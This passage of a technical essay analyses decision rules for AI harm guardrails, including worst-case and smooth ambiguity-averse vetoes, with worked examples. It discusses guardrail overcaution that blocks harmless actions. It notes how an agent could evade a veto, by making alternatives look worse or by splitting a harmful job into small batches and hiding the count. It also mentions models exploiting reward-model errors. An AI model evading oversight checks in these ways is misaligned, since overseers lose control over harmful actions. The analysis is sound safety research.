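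The agent usually picks arms with high expected rewards but sometimes tries others, and it updates its posterior after every reward. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The explosion limit is an estimate of the best arm's average reward across episodes, about 4.1.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of the harm threshold C. One guardrail used the true hypothesis, which is unavailable in practice, to show the best a harm threshold could achieve.

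| Guardrail | Harm probability it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | The true one | Almost no explosions at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average-harm veto | The average over the posterior | No explosions at small C, frequent ones at larger C |
| Worst-case veto, α near 1 | The highest among very few hypotheses | Few rejections, frequent explosions |
| Worst-case veto, α near 0 | The highest among many hypotheses | Almost every action rejected, few explosions, little reward |
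| Veto for independent data | That of the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability | About as cautious as the worst-case veto with α near 0 |

With α near 0, the worst-case veto rejected almost everything, even when C was fairly large. Raising α at first increased both reward and explosions. At C = 0.1, reward fell again when α was high because so many episodes ended early. At middle values of α, the worst-case veto performed much like the average-harm veto, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

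In a 2024 version of the experiment, Bengio and colleagues set the explosion limit separately for each episode, at the average reward of that episode's best arm. The worst-case veto was just as sensitive to α in this version, so its overcaution doesn't depend on how the limit is set.

The first step of an episode shows why a small α is so costly. All 1,024 hypotheses start out equally probable, so any α up to 1/1,024 puts all of them in the credible set. Under the most alarming one, every feature pays, and an arm's average reward is simply its number of features. An arm with three features then has a 13 per cent chance of paying more than 4.1. At C = 0.1 the worst-case veto rejects that arm and every arm with more features, but a random arm has five features on average. The following figures are calculations from the set-up, not results that Bengio and colleagues reported:

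| Threshold C | Veto | Most features an allowed arm can have | Episodes with no allowed arm at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Worst-case, α below 0.001 | 2 | 57% |
| 0.1 | Average-harm | 4 | 1% |
| 0.01 | Worst-case, α below 0.001 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | Average-harm | 2 | 57% |

When all posteriors are equal, the hypothesis with the largest product is the most alarming one, so the veto for independent data gives the same verdicts at this step as the worst-case veto with a small α.

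Even if some arm is allowed, the agent learns little from it, because an arm with two features provides evidence only about those two. With C = 0.1 and an α small enough to keep all the hypotheses under consideration, an arm stays blocked for the whole episode if it has three or more features that no allowed arm shares.

### What the guarantee demands

The chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the credible set is at most α divided by its prior, which here is 1/1,024. So the probability that the highest harm estimate never falls below the true one is at least

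$$1-1024\,\alpha$$

The formula guarantees 95 per cent coverage only if α is below about 0.00005. At α = 0.0005 it guarantees only 49 per cent, and above about 0.001 it gives no guarantee.

The guarantee is therefore informative only when α is below 1/1,024. At those values, the guardrail's set initially contains every hypothesis, and the guardrail rejects almost everything. To get the guarantee at C = 0.1, a designer would have to accept that 57 per cent of episodes end before the agent has done anything.

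At α = 0.1, by contrast, the credible set starts with only ten of the 1,024 hypotheses, because the nth of a group of tied hypotheses qualifies only if n is at most 1/α. Which ten depends on how the program breaks ties, and the truth has about a 1 per cent chance of being among them. The theorem therefore does not account for the worst-case veto's performance at the settings where it did reasonably well in the experiment.

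Because the formula is pessimistic, its limit on harm can hold even when the truth is missing from the set, as long as some other member predicts at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues tested this with an agent that picked arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or explosions. At larger values of α, the highest estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the formula guarantees, but mostly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The limit is therefore a weak safeguard, because it tends to fail for the most dangerous actions.

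The experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst case to the average, but its set-up favours averaging. The program draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the weights in the average are right. The worst-case veto is meant for situations where the weights may be badly wrong, and the experiment does not test any.

### How large the credible set can get

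A hypothesis list for the real world would need far more than 1,024 entries, so the prior of the true hypothesis, and therefore α, would probably have to be much smaller. Bengio and colleagues give an inequality that limits how many hypotheses the smaller α would admit.

Go through the hypotheses from the most to the least probable, keeping a running total of their posteriors. Each member of the credible set supplies at least a share α of the total up to and including itself, so it multiplies the previous total by at least 1/(1 − α). If the set has N members and the most probable hypothesis has posterior w₁,

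$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{credible set}} w_i\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{N-1} w_1$$

The left side can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$N\;\le\;1+\frac{\ln(1/w_1)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}\;\approx\;1+\frac{\ln(1/w_1)}{\alpha}$$

A second limit, which doesn't depend on w₁, is that the set can never have more than 1/α members. The hypotheses are ordered from most to least probable, so the nth supplies at most 1/n of the total probability of the first n. To be in the set, it must supply at least a fraction α of that total, so n can be at most 1/α.

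For 95 per cent coverage, α has to be just below 0.05 times the prior of the truth:

| Prior of the truth | α | Largest set if w₁ = 0.5 | Largest set for any w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 693 | 1,000 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 69,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | 14 million | 20 million |

The set can grow tenfold each time the prior probability of the true hypothesis falls tenfold. These are upper limits, and the set may be much smaller if the data separate the hypotheses well. But one member is enough to block an action. Suppose that each credible hypothesis had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly putting a harmless action above the threshold, independently of the others. The action would be allowed 37 per cent of the time with 100 hypotheses, and about once in 23,000 times with 1,000. Real hypotheses would share many errors, which would reduce the problem,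 but probably not enough to make a set with millions of members usable.

### Alarming hypotheses that fit every observation

More data might not shrink the set, because an alarming hypothesis can fit a dataset of any size. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep such hypotheses from hampering an agent too much.

One way to construct such a hypothesis is to copy the true account of the world, as in Cohen and Hutter's work, and add a clause under which one particular action that nobody has tried is harmful. The copy's only disadvantage is its longer description. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a clause of k bits makes the hypothesis 2ᵏ times less probable than the truth, and this ratio stays the same until someone tries the action.

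Evidence for the truth therefore raises the posteriors of its alarming copies by the same factor, so overcaution can get worse as the guardrail gets more data. Suppose the truth takes 20 bits to describe, so its prior is about one in a million, and the designer sets α at 0.05 times that. After a lot of data, the posterior of the truth has risen to one half. A copy with a 23-bit clause then has a posterior of about 0.00000006, which is just above α, so it is in the credible set. Twenty-three bits are enough to pick out one action from a list of about eight million. All eight million copies can be in the set at once, since their posteriors add up to the remaining half. If each copy makes a different action harmful, the guardrail blocks eight million harmless actions, although the average harm probability of each is only about 0.00000006.

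Copies like these are also useful, because they are why Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids unprecedented disasters. If one of the eight million clauses were true, the designer would be glad of the veto. Before anyone has tried the actions, no observation distinguishes the true warning from the false ones, so a worst-case guardrail has to obey all of them or none.

A designer can escape paralysis only by adding information from somewhere else, such as a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, or an assumption that similar situations have similar results. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that has no mentor. In each round, the agent sees a new input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a task policy it already has. Following the policy can bring a limited gain or an unlimited loss, but the reward can't change faster than a fixed rate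 as the input changes. The agent marks out a trusted region of inputs and acts within it unless the evidence already proves that acting would be harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the gap between the agent's average reward per round and the best policy's shrinks towards zero.

Assuming that similar actions have similar effects rules out most alarming copies. A clause could no longer make one action disastrous while leaving similar actions harmless, so experience with those actions would be evidence against the clause. But the assumption is doubtful for an AI agent on a computer, where two commands that differ by one character can have completely different effects. A designer who relied on it would remove some true warnings along with the false ones.

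### Options that the rule does not rank

The unanimity rule can fail to give advice even when no option is dangerous, which is why Bewley added inertia. The worst-case veto avoids this problem by treating disagreement between hypotheses as a reason to reject. It rejects deleting the old files, which is risky only under hypothesis B, and it would also reject an action with a 0.5 probability of harm under both hypotheses. A reviewer would want to know whether the hypotheses disagreed, because an hour spent checking who uses the files might settle the first case but not the second.

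Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that leaving some options unranked can be useful for safety. In the game they study, an AI assistant learns what a person wants by observing her choices, and it can act, defer to her or do nothing. The assistant will always be willing to defer if she is fully rational. Otherwise, it will remain under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

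Developers usually train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and a person has to pick one even if she can't compare them. If she sees the same pair again, she may pick the other answer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look less than fully rational to the assistant, although she merely had no preference. An assistant that mistakes this for irrationality, and is too certain about what she wants, has less reason to defer to her. They conclude that an assistant should be able to represent options as incomparable.

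Their uncertainty is about a person's preferences, while the guardrail's is mainly about the world, but the lesson partly applies. A guardrail could report disagreement among credible hypotheses as a separate result, and the system could then ask a person or collect evidence. Asking a person helps only if she can find out information the guardrail lacks. If she has the same hypotheses and data, asking her only changes who makes the decision.

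### Precaution against everything

In the bandit experiment, abstention is safe by construction, because an episode with no allowed arms simply ends. In many real situations, abstaining can also cause harm. Environmental law has long faced a similar problem. Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, a government should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm even if scientists have not established that it does. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including both regulation and inaction, when all of them carry some risk of serious harm. Banning the insecticide DDT may protect wildlife, but it may also let malaria spread. Refusing to build nuclear power stations avoids one danger but may prolong the use of coal.

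Sunstein also explained why people still think the principle gives guidance. They notice some risks and neglect others, for instance because a recent accident makes one danger easy to imagine, or because they assume that leaving nature alone is safe. A worst-case veto produces clear verdicts in much the same way, by leaving out the harm from not acting.

Suppose an agent proposes to install a security patch on a running server. Under hypothesis 1, attackers are already using the flaw the patch would fix. Under hypothesis 2, nobody knows about the flaw, and the main danger is that the patch breaks something. The harm threshold C is 0.03.

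| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Abstain | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

Different rules lead to different decisions:

- The fixed-threshold veto blocks the patch because 0.04 is above 0.03, and the system abstains.
- If abstention has to pass the same test, it fails too, and nothing is allowed. This is Sunstein's paralysis.
- Maxmin between the two options installs the patch, because 0.04 is a better worst case than 0.06.
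- The unanimity rule stays with the status quo, because the patch is better under hypothesis 1 and worse under hypothesis 2.

If hypothesis 1 is true, the fixed-threshold veto leaves the company with a harm probability of 0.06, twice the threshold. The theorem still holds, since it covers only the actions the veto allows.

The maxmin rule cannot cause this kind of paralysis, because at least one option always has the best worst case, however bad the options are. Sunstein's objection therefore applies to thresholds, not to reasoning from the worst case. He also accepts a narrower principle against catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

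In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the maxmin approach, but only under conditions that he takes from John Rawls. The decision makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and the other options must have possible results that are unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic. Under these conditions, caution gives up little that the decision makers value and may prevent a disaster.

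By that standard, the worst-case veto suits only some of an AI agent's actions. Ordering materials for a dangerous virus meets the conditions, as long as the company can do without the order. The patch doesn't, because the cautious option is also dangerous. Deleting old files usually doesn't either, since a company with backups could accept the worst result. Gardiner requires the dangers to be realistic, which serves the same purpose as the entry requirement for the credible set, but a tiny α defeats that purpose by admitting millions of far-fetched clauses.

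Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, replied to Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the principle as a family of rules, each specifying how much harm is at stake, how much evidence of the danger is needed, and what precaution to take. If a rule also forbids the precaution it recommends, a government cannot apply it consistently and has chosen too strict a version. Steel's main example is climate change. A rule against activities that could plausibly lead to catastrophe supports cutting emissions, but it does not forbid a carbon tax, since there is no comparable case that the tax would lead to catastrophe.

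Steel's test rejects a threshold of C = 0.03 for the patch, because the rule then forbids both options. If the designer raises the threshold until the rule permits one of them, it permits the patch first, at 0.04. Raising the threshold in this way always selects the maxmin choice.

Both replies rebut the charge that precaution is incoherent, but they give up the fixed guarantee about harm that the guardrail's designers wanted, because the threshold rises whenever every option fails. An agent that wanted approval for a dangerous action could also try to create a situation in which every alternative looked worse.

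### What to compare an action with

The choice between these rules depends on how the designer values abstention. The veto in effect gives abstention a fixed value, which is reasonable when abstaining is nearly harmless whichever hypothesis is true, as it usually is when an agent leaves a few old files alone. The patch example doesn't meet this condition, because abstaining does twelve times as much harm under one hypothesis as under the other.

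A guardrail could instead limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with abstaining. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail does roughly this, using a single prediction of harm. The patch lowers the probability of harm by 0.02 under hypothesis 1 and raises it by 0.005 under hypothesis 2. A guardrail that allowed an increase of up to 0.01 under every credible hypothesis would allow the patch. If it allowed no increase, it would block the patch and would be following the unanimity rule with abstention as the status quo.

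The designer could also put the comparison into the definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses a self-driving car that hits a safety fence and mildly injures Bob, when the alternative was a possibly worse crash into a stationary car. The car harmed Bob compared with a default in which he is unhurt. But the paper counts an injury as "strict harm" only if the alternative would not have been worse, so the car did him no strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that its policy was justified. A guardrail that counted every injury as harm might forbid the car to steer into the fence. A guardrail that counted only strict harm could allow it, but each hypothesis would then have to predict what would have happened otherwise as well as what will happen.

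What counts as "abstention" depends on the situation. An agent deciding whether to delete files abstains by leaving them alone. But for an agent already running the pumps of a cooling system, either stopping or carrying on could count as doing nothing. If stopping were safer under some hypotheses and carrying on were safer under others, the unanimity rule would keep to whichever counted as the status quo.

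Comparing an action with abstaining can also lead a guardrail to approve dangerous actions when abstaining is dangerous too. If abstaining has a harm probability of 0.5 under every hypothesis, an action with a harm probability of 0.45 passes any test that measures only the increase in harm probability. Approving it is right if the danger was there anyway, but the agent may have created the danger. Suppose an agent has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system, and stopping would now be more dangerous than finishing. A relative test would then approve every remaining step. To prevent this, the guardrail has to check before the first step whether the project would reach a point where it can't be stopped safely.

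The fallback needs the same scrutiny. If a designer can find one that stays below the threshold under every credible hypothesis, such as disconnecting the unpatched server from the internet while an engineer looks at it, then a fixed threshold will always allow at least one option, and the choice between the rules matters much less. If no such fallback exists, a veto that ignores the harm from abstaining will sometimes lead to the more dangerous option, so the guardrail has to compare the options.

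## Smooth ambiguity aversion as a graded rule

The worst-case veto gives each hypothesis either full power to block an action or none, while the average-harm veto weights each hypothesis by its posterior. Economists also have rules in between, which always take the posterior into account but give extra weight to alarming predictions. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) introduced the model behind these rules. That model is now the main alternative to maxmin.

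### Separating beliefs from caution

To value an option in this model, take its expected utility under each hypothesis, apply an increasing function φ to each result, and average the transformed numbers by the hypotheses' weights:

$$V(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\varphi\bigl(E_{P_i}[u(f)]\bigr)$$

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with averaged probabilities. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as expected utility rises, a fall in expected utility under one hypothesis outweighs an equal rise under another of the same weight. The person then dislikes options whose expected utility depends on which hypothesis is true.

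Suppose that in the 120-ball version of Ellsberg's urn, the eighty balls that are not black are either all red or all yellow. Each possibility has a weight of one half, and φ is the square root function.

| Bet | Chance of winning if all red | Chance if all yellow | Average | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (black) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| f2 (red) | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.408 |
| f3 (black or yellow) | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.789 |
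| f4 (red or yellow) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

The model ranks f1 above f2 and f4 above f3, as most people do, although the average chance is the same within each pair.

The weights represent what the person believes, and the curve of φ represents how much she dislikes ambiguity. In a working version of the paper, Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. She may think there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but that judgement is much vaguer than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, so she may want to be more careful with it.

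Maxmin's set of distributions mixes the strength of the evidence with the desired level of caution, and so does α in the worst-case veto. A designer who lowers α from 0.01 to 0.0001 may think the evidence is weak or may want more caution, and the number doesn't show which. With a smooth rule, the weights come from the data by Bayes' rule, and whoever is responsible for the risk chooses φ, which sets the level of caution. Engineers who disagree about a veto can then find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how careful to be.

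### An exponential veto

To turn the model into a guardrail, let harm have a utility of −1, and let abstention be worth −C under every hypothesis, as in the comparison with maxmin. A convenient choice of φ is −exp(−θx), where a larger θ means more caution. The guardrail then rejects an action if

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln\sum_i w_i\,e^{\theta h_i}\;>\;C$$

The left side, which we call the action's score, is in the same units as a harm probability. If an action's harm probability is 0.006 under every hypothesis, its score is 0.006 whatever θ is. If the harm probability then rises by 0.005 under every hypothesis, the score also rises by 0.005. Klibanoff and colleagues derived the exponential form from a general version of this property, which they call constant ambiguity aversion.

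In the file example, hypothesis A has a posterior of 0.99 and a harm probability of 0.001, and B has 0.01 and 0.5. With C = 0.01, the results are:

| θ | Score of the deletion | B's share of the sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.006 | 1% | Allow |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 3% | Allow |
| 10 | 0.091 | 60% | Reject |
| 50 | 0.41 | Almost 100% | Reject |
| Very large | 0.5 | Almost 100% | Reject |

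As θ increases, the score rises from the average towards the worst case, and the verdict changes at a θ of about 2.2. An action with a known harm probability of 0.006 passes at every θ.

Under the smooth veto, unlike the worst-case veto, the weight a hypothesis needs to block an action depends on how much harm that hypothesis predicts. The next table gives the weight at which one hypothesis blocks an action if all the others predict no harm, again with C = 0.01.

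| θ | It predicts 0.02 | It predicts 0.1 | It predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 48% | 6% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 38% | 0.4% | About 1 in 110 billion |

A moderate θ can reduce the overcaution caused by far-fetched hypotheses. In the earlier example, eight million alarming copies of the true hypothesis, each with a posterior of about 0.00000006, blocked eight million harmless actions. At θ = 10, each of those actions scores about 0.00013 and passes. But if one of the warnings is true, the guardrail now allows the harmful action too. At θ = 15, it blocks all eight million actions again.

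As θ grows very large, the score approaches the highest harm probability under any hypothesis with nonzero weight, whereas the worst-case veto considers only hypotheses in its credible set. A broad list of hypotheses will nearly always include one that gives the action a high probability of harm. A designer who wants a high θ would therefore still need a credible set, and would apply the formula only to its members.

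### Which reversals remain

In the two-server example, the hypotheses agree before the coin toss, so the restart scores 0.01 at every θ. After the toss, they give 0.018 and 0.002. The score is then about 0.0116 at θ = 50 and reaches the threshold of 0.015 only at about θ = 220. At lower values of θ, the guardrail approves the restart both before and after the toss, so the designer has no reason to hide the result.

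Under the smooth rule, this reversal still occurs, but only once θ is high enough. At θ = 50, it occurs for any threshold between 0.01 and 0.0116. The θ at which reversals begin also depends on the size of the harm. If restarting the wrong server did harm with probability 0.2, and C were 0.15, they would begin at θ = 22.

The opposite reversal, in which a veto turns into an approval whatever a test shows, cannot happen under the smooth veto if the weights follow Bayes' rule. Write k for a possible result, P(k) for its averaged probability, and w and h with a subscript k for the weights and harm probabilities after that result. Because the exponential curve is convex,

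$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{\theta h_i}\;\le\;\sum_k P(k)\sum_i w_{i,k}\,e^{\theta h_{i,k}}$$

If the score after every result is at most C, the right side is at most exp(θC), so the score beforehand is also at most C. An agent therefore cannot run a test that is certain to turn a veto into an approval. This matters more for safety than the coin example, where the reversal only means a restart for the company.

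The smooth veto can still block the evidence that would correct it. At θ = 10, it blocks the file deletion until B's posterior falls below about 0.06 per cent. Four harmless deletions would lower the posterior that far, but the guardrail never allows the first. At θ = 50, 31 harmless deletions would be needed.

### Consistency and the exponential form

Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, worked out when a smooth rule can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. They consider a person who learns which of two events has occurred, and they assume that φ is strictly concave and smooth. She can have both properties only in one of these cases:

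- Every hypothesis is already certain which event will occur.
- The hypotheses disagree only about how likely each event is, and agree about everything that follows it.
- φ is exponential, and for any given probability of the events, her beliefs about what follows one are independent of her beliefs about what follows the other. Her ranking of options after an event must also be the same whatever probability that event had.

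The coin example fits none of them. Both hypotheses give each result a probability of one half but differ about what follows, and the same hypothesis is true whichever way the coin lands.

A designer could make the example fit the exponential case by adding recombined hypotheses, much as rectangular sets do for maxmin. But Savochkin and colleagues' formula multiplies θ by the probability of the observed event, so a consistent guardrail must halve its θ after a toss with even odds. After ten tosses θ would be about a thousandth of its original value, and the guardrail would end up averaging over the hypotheses.

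The alternative is to work backwards and apply the rule afresh at each step. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2024) prove that φ must be exponential for anyone who values plans this way and always prefers a plan that gives better results in every state. Their result concerns streams of payoffs over time, in a setting where each period is like a draw from a new urn, so the person learns nothing from the past. They find no such restriction when there is only one payoff, at the end. The result therefore supports the exponential form for some planners, but it does not settle whether a guardrail that learns should use it.

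Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, derives the exponential form differently, with an awkward consequence for guardrails. In this model, the decision maker doubts both the weights on the hypotheses and each hypothesis itself, with a separate caution parameter for each kind of doubt. Hashidate proves that the two layers reduce to a single exponential rule exactly when the parameters are equal, and that no other φ achieves this.

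The single rule depends only on the averaged probabilities, and harm is a yes-or-no event, so a guardrail built this way would depend only on the average harm probability. With both parameters at 10, the file deletion would score about 0.489, the same as an action with a known harm probability of 0.006. The guardrail would be an average-harm veto with a much lower threshold. To penalise disagreement itself, a designer has to be more cautious about the weights on the hypotheses than about the individual hypotheses.

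### Harm in small pieces

Smooth caution also weakens when an agent divides its work. Suppose the agent deletes the files in 100 batches, each with a hundredth of the original harm probability under each hypothesis. The designer also divides the threshold by 100, to 0.0001. At θ = 10, each batch scores about 0.00006 and passes, although the guardrail would reject the deletion if it were done all at once. The worst-case veto would block every batch, because each has a harm probability of 0.005 under B.

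The exponential curve is almost straight over such short distances, so the score is close to the average. Economists have met the same problem in models where time runs continuously. *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (2025) recounts a 2013 result by Skiadas that smooth ambiguity aversion fades in such models, and an earlier remedy by Gindrat and Lefoll, who made the rule depend on the length of the time step. The designer could adapt the guardrail similarly by multiplying θ by 100 when the agent splits the job into 100 batches. Each batch then scores 0.0009 and fails. However, the designer has to know the number of batches in advance, and an agent looking for approval would have a reason to conceal it.

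### Epstein's objection

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, doubts that the model separates beliefs from caution. He adds to Ellsberg's experiment a second urn with three balls, one labelled r and the others labelled b or g in an unknown mix. The label on a ball drawn from this urn determines the contents of the original urn, which always has one red ball. The other two are one blue and one green if the label is r, both blue if it is b, and both green if it is g.

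People can bet on the colour of a ball from the ordinary urn or on the label from the second urn. The model allows ambiguity aversion in bets on the colour, but it applies plain expected utility to bets on the label, since the label determines which hypothesis about the ordinary urn is true. Epstein finds this backwards, because people know even less about the labels than about the colours.

He then considers a larger second urn with 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In the first scenario nobody knows how the remaining 60 divide between b and g, and in the second there are at least 20 of each. A bet on blue from the ordinary urn seems less ambiguous in the second scenario, so it should be worth more. But the three labels have equal weights in both scenarios by symmetry, so only a change in φ could explain the difference. If φ changes with the situation, it isn't a fixed attitude, and we can't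 justify measuring it in one setting and using it in another.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012), argues that Epstein left out some of the information. It describes each state by both draws and treats each possible composition of the second urn as a separate hypothesis. With six balls, two of them labelled r, there are five such compositions. The model then produces ambiguity aversion about both urns, and more of it about the labels. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme compositions, which changes the weights but not φ.

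Epstein anticipated this answer and objected that no behaviour could refute the assumption about bets on hypotheses if a theorist may always enlarge the set of states. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that experimenters can test the assumption with two physical urns, and that theorists should choose the states based on the available information rather than the results.

The reply answers the paradox by changing what counts as a hypothesis, but that choice can decide whether a guardrail vetoes an action. If the designer lists A and B separately, the file deletion scores 0.091 at θ = 10. If she lists a single hypothesis on which the files have a 1 per cent chance of being in use, the deletion scores 0.006 and passes, even though the probabilities are the same. The worst-case veto is just as sensitive to this choice, whereas averaging gives 0.006 either way. Before choosing θ, a designer therefore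 needs a principle for deciding which uncertainties belong within a hypothesis and which belong between hypotheses.

### What becomes of the guarantee

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee for the worst-case veto has a weaker counterpart here. The sum in the score is at least as large as the true hypothesis's own term. If w\* and h\* are the posterior and harm probability of the truth, any action that passes must satisfy

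$$h^{*}\;\le\;C+\frac{\ln(1/w^{*})}{\theta}$$

By the share-price argument, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that w\* never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05 and C = 0.01, the limits on the true harm probability are:

| Prior of the truth | θ = 10 | θ = 50 | θ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| 0.000001 | No limit | 0.35 | 0.044 |

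The worst-case veto can keep the limit at C if α is small enough. The smooth veto guarantees very little at the moderate values of θ that avoid the worst-case veto's overcaution, but its guarantee has the advantage of weakening gradually. If the truth has a tenth of the prior that the designer assumed, the worst-case veto's limit on the chance of losing the truth becomes ten times higher, while the smooth veto's limit on harm at θ = 50 rises by 0.046.

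The smooth veto needs good posterior weights at every check, whereas the worst-case veto uses them only to decide which hypotheses to admit. Moderate errors in the weights have a fairly small effect on the smooth veto's score. If every weight is within a factor of ten of the correct one, the score is off by at most 2.3/θ, or 0.046 at θ = 50.

A missing hypothesis is a bigger problem. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training a network to generate hypotheses, using a method that pushes it to cover all the plausible ones. A guardrail would then have to work from a sample of them. If it drew 100 hypotheses in the file example, it would have a 37 per cent chance of missing B, and in that case the score at θ = 50 would be 0.001 instead of 0.41. Rare hypotheses matter more at a higher θ, so the guardrail needs larger samples to find them.

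### Who sets θ

Data can't determine θ, because θ expresses how much caution is worth. One way to choose it is to ask the people responsible for the risk about a simple case, in which two hypotheses are equally probable and an action has a harm probability of zero under one and 0.1 under the other. They are asked what known harm probability would be just as bad. Someone who answers 0.05 is averaging the two probabilities. An answer of 0.06 implies a θ of about 8, and 0.07 implies about 18.

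Those answers look close, but the file deletion scores 0.054 under one and 0.24 under the other. Few people could confidently defend the difference between 0.06 and 0.07, so a designer should at least check whether the verdict stays the same across a range of values. The developer also benefits from a low θ, which means fewer vetoes, while other people may suffer the harm. That is a reason to let someone else set θ, or at least to publish it.

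### Learning agents with smooth caution

Researchers were training agents with rules like this well before the current guardrail proposals. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) applied the exponential formula to a posterior over models of the agent's environment, with expected reward in place of harm. Over about 100 runs in a small grid world, the cautious agent behaved almost exactly like a neutral one, and the number of falls differed only slightly.

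In an option-pricing task, the mildest cautious setting produced an overly cautious agent, while two stronger settings produced agents much like an ordinary one. According to the formula, stronger settings should produce more caution. The experiments therefore give little evidence that a designer can control an agent's caution just by adjusting θ.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) let agents learn their attitude to ambiguity. They started from meta-learning, in which an agent with memory trains on many tasks until it can adapt to new ones. This usually produces an agent that averages over its uncertainty. They added an ensemble, a group of models that tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and trained the agent to respond to the disagreement. The agents became sensitive to ambiguity without a fixed θ. The paper defines ambiguity aversion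 by the maxmin formula, but what the agents learn depends on what happened in training when the models disagreed. A designer who wants a known degree of caution would have to control those training experiences.

More recent work has found limits on planning with such rules. Dynamic programming, the standard way to plan over many steps, computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows that only two attitudes to an unknown environment allow this in general, the pure worst case and the pure best case. The result assumes that the environment stays the same throughout, and that the rule depends only on the distribution of possible values and never prefers a lower value to a higher one. The exponential rule fails because multiplying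 all rewards by ten doesn't multiply its values by ten.

Dynamic programming also fails when the agent averages over its uncertainty. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 at each step until the process ends, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. The chance of continuing is unknown, but it is the same at every step and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average value is 1.386, but one step of dynamic programming gives 1.347 because it treats the chance of continuing as if it were drawn again. This is an argument for the worst-case rule if ease of planning matters most. It doesn't rule out smooth ambiguity aversion in an agent that plans with more information than the current state, or in a guardrail that only checks single actions.

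Some methods apply caution inside each step instead. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a risk measure over the current posterior. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates the posterior between stages, so the agent approaches optimal behaviour as the posterior settles on the true environment. A guardrail's posterior may never settle this way, because two hypotheses about harm can fit all the data equally well.

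The exponential formula also appears in language model training. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so some researchers use several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that three common ways of combining the scores are versions of the exponential rule. Two of them, taking the mean and taking the minimum, are the rule's extremes. The third, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, matches the rule exactly if the uncertainty follows a bell curve.

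They tie the degree of caution to a setting that developers already use to keep the trained model close to its starting point, though they note that the two have different roles and need not be equal. They also recommend the variance method as a default for small ensembles, because a few reward models provide too little data to estimate anything more detailed. With five reward models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

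That default would work badly for a guardrail. For the file deletion at θ = 10, the equivalent shortcut adds five times the variance to the average and gives a score of 0.018, instead of the exact 0.091. With a threshold of 0.02, the shortcut would allow a deletion that the exact rule would reject. A bell curve is symmetric, but a guardrail most needs to catch cases where a single improbable hypothesis predicts a great deal of harm.

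## Vetoing by average harm and by expected utility

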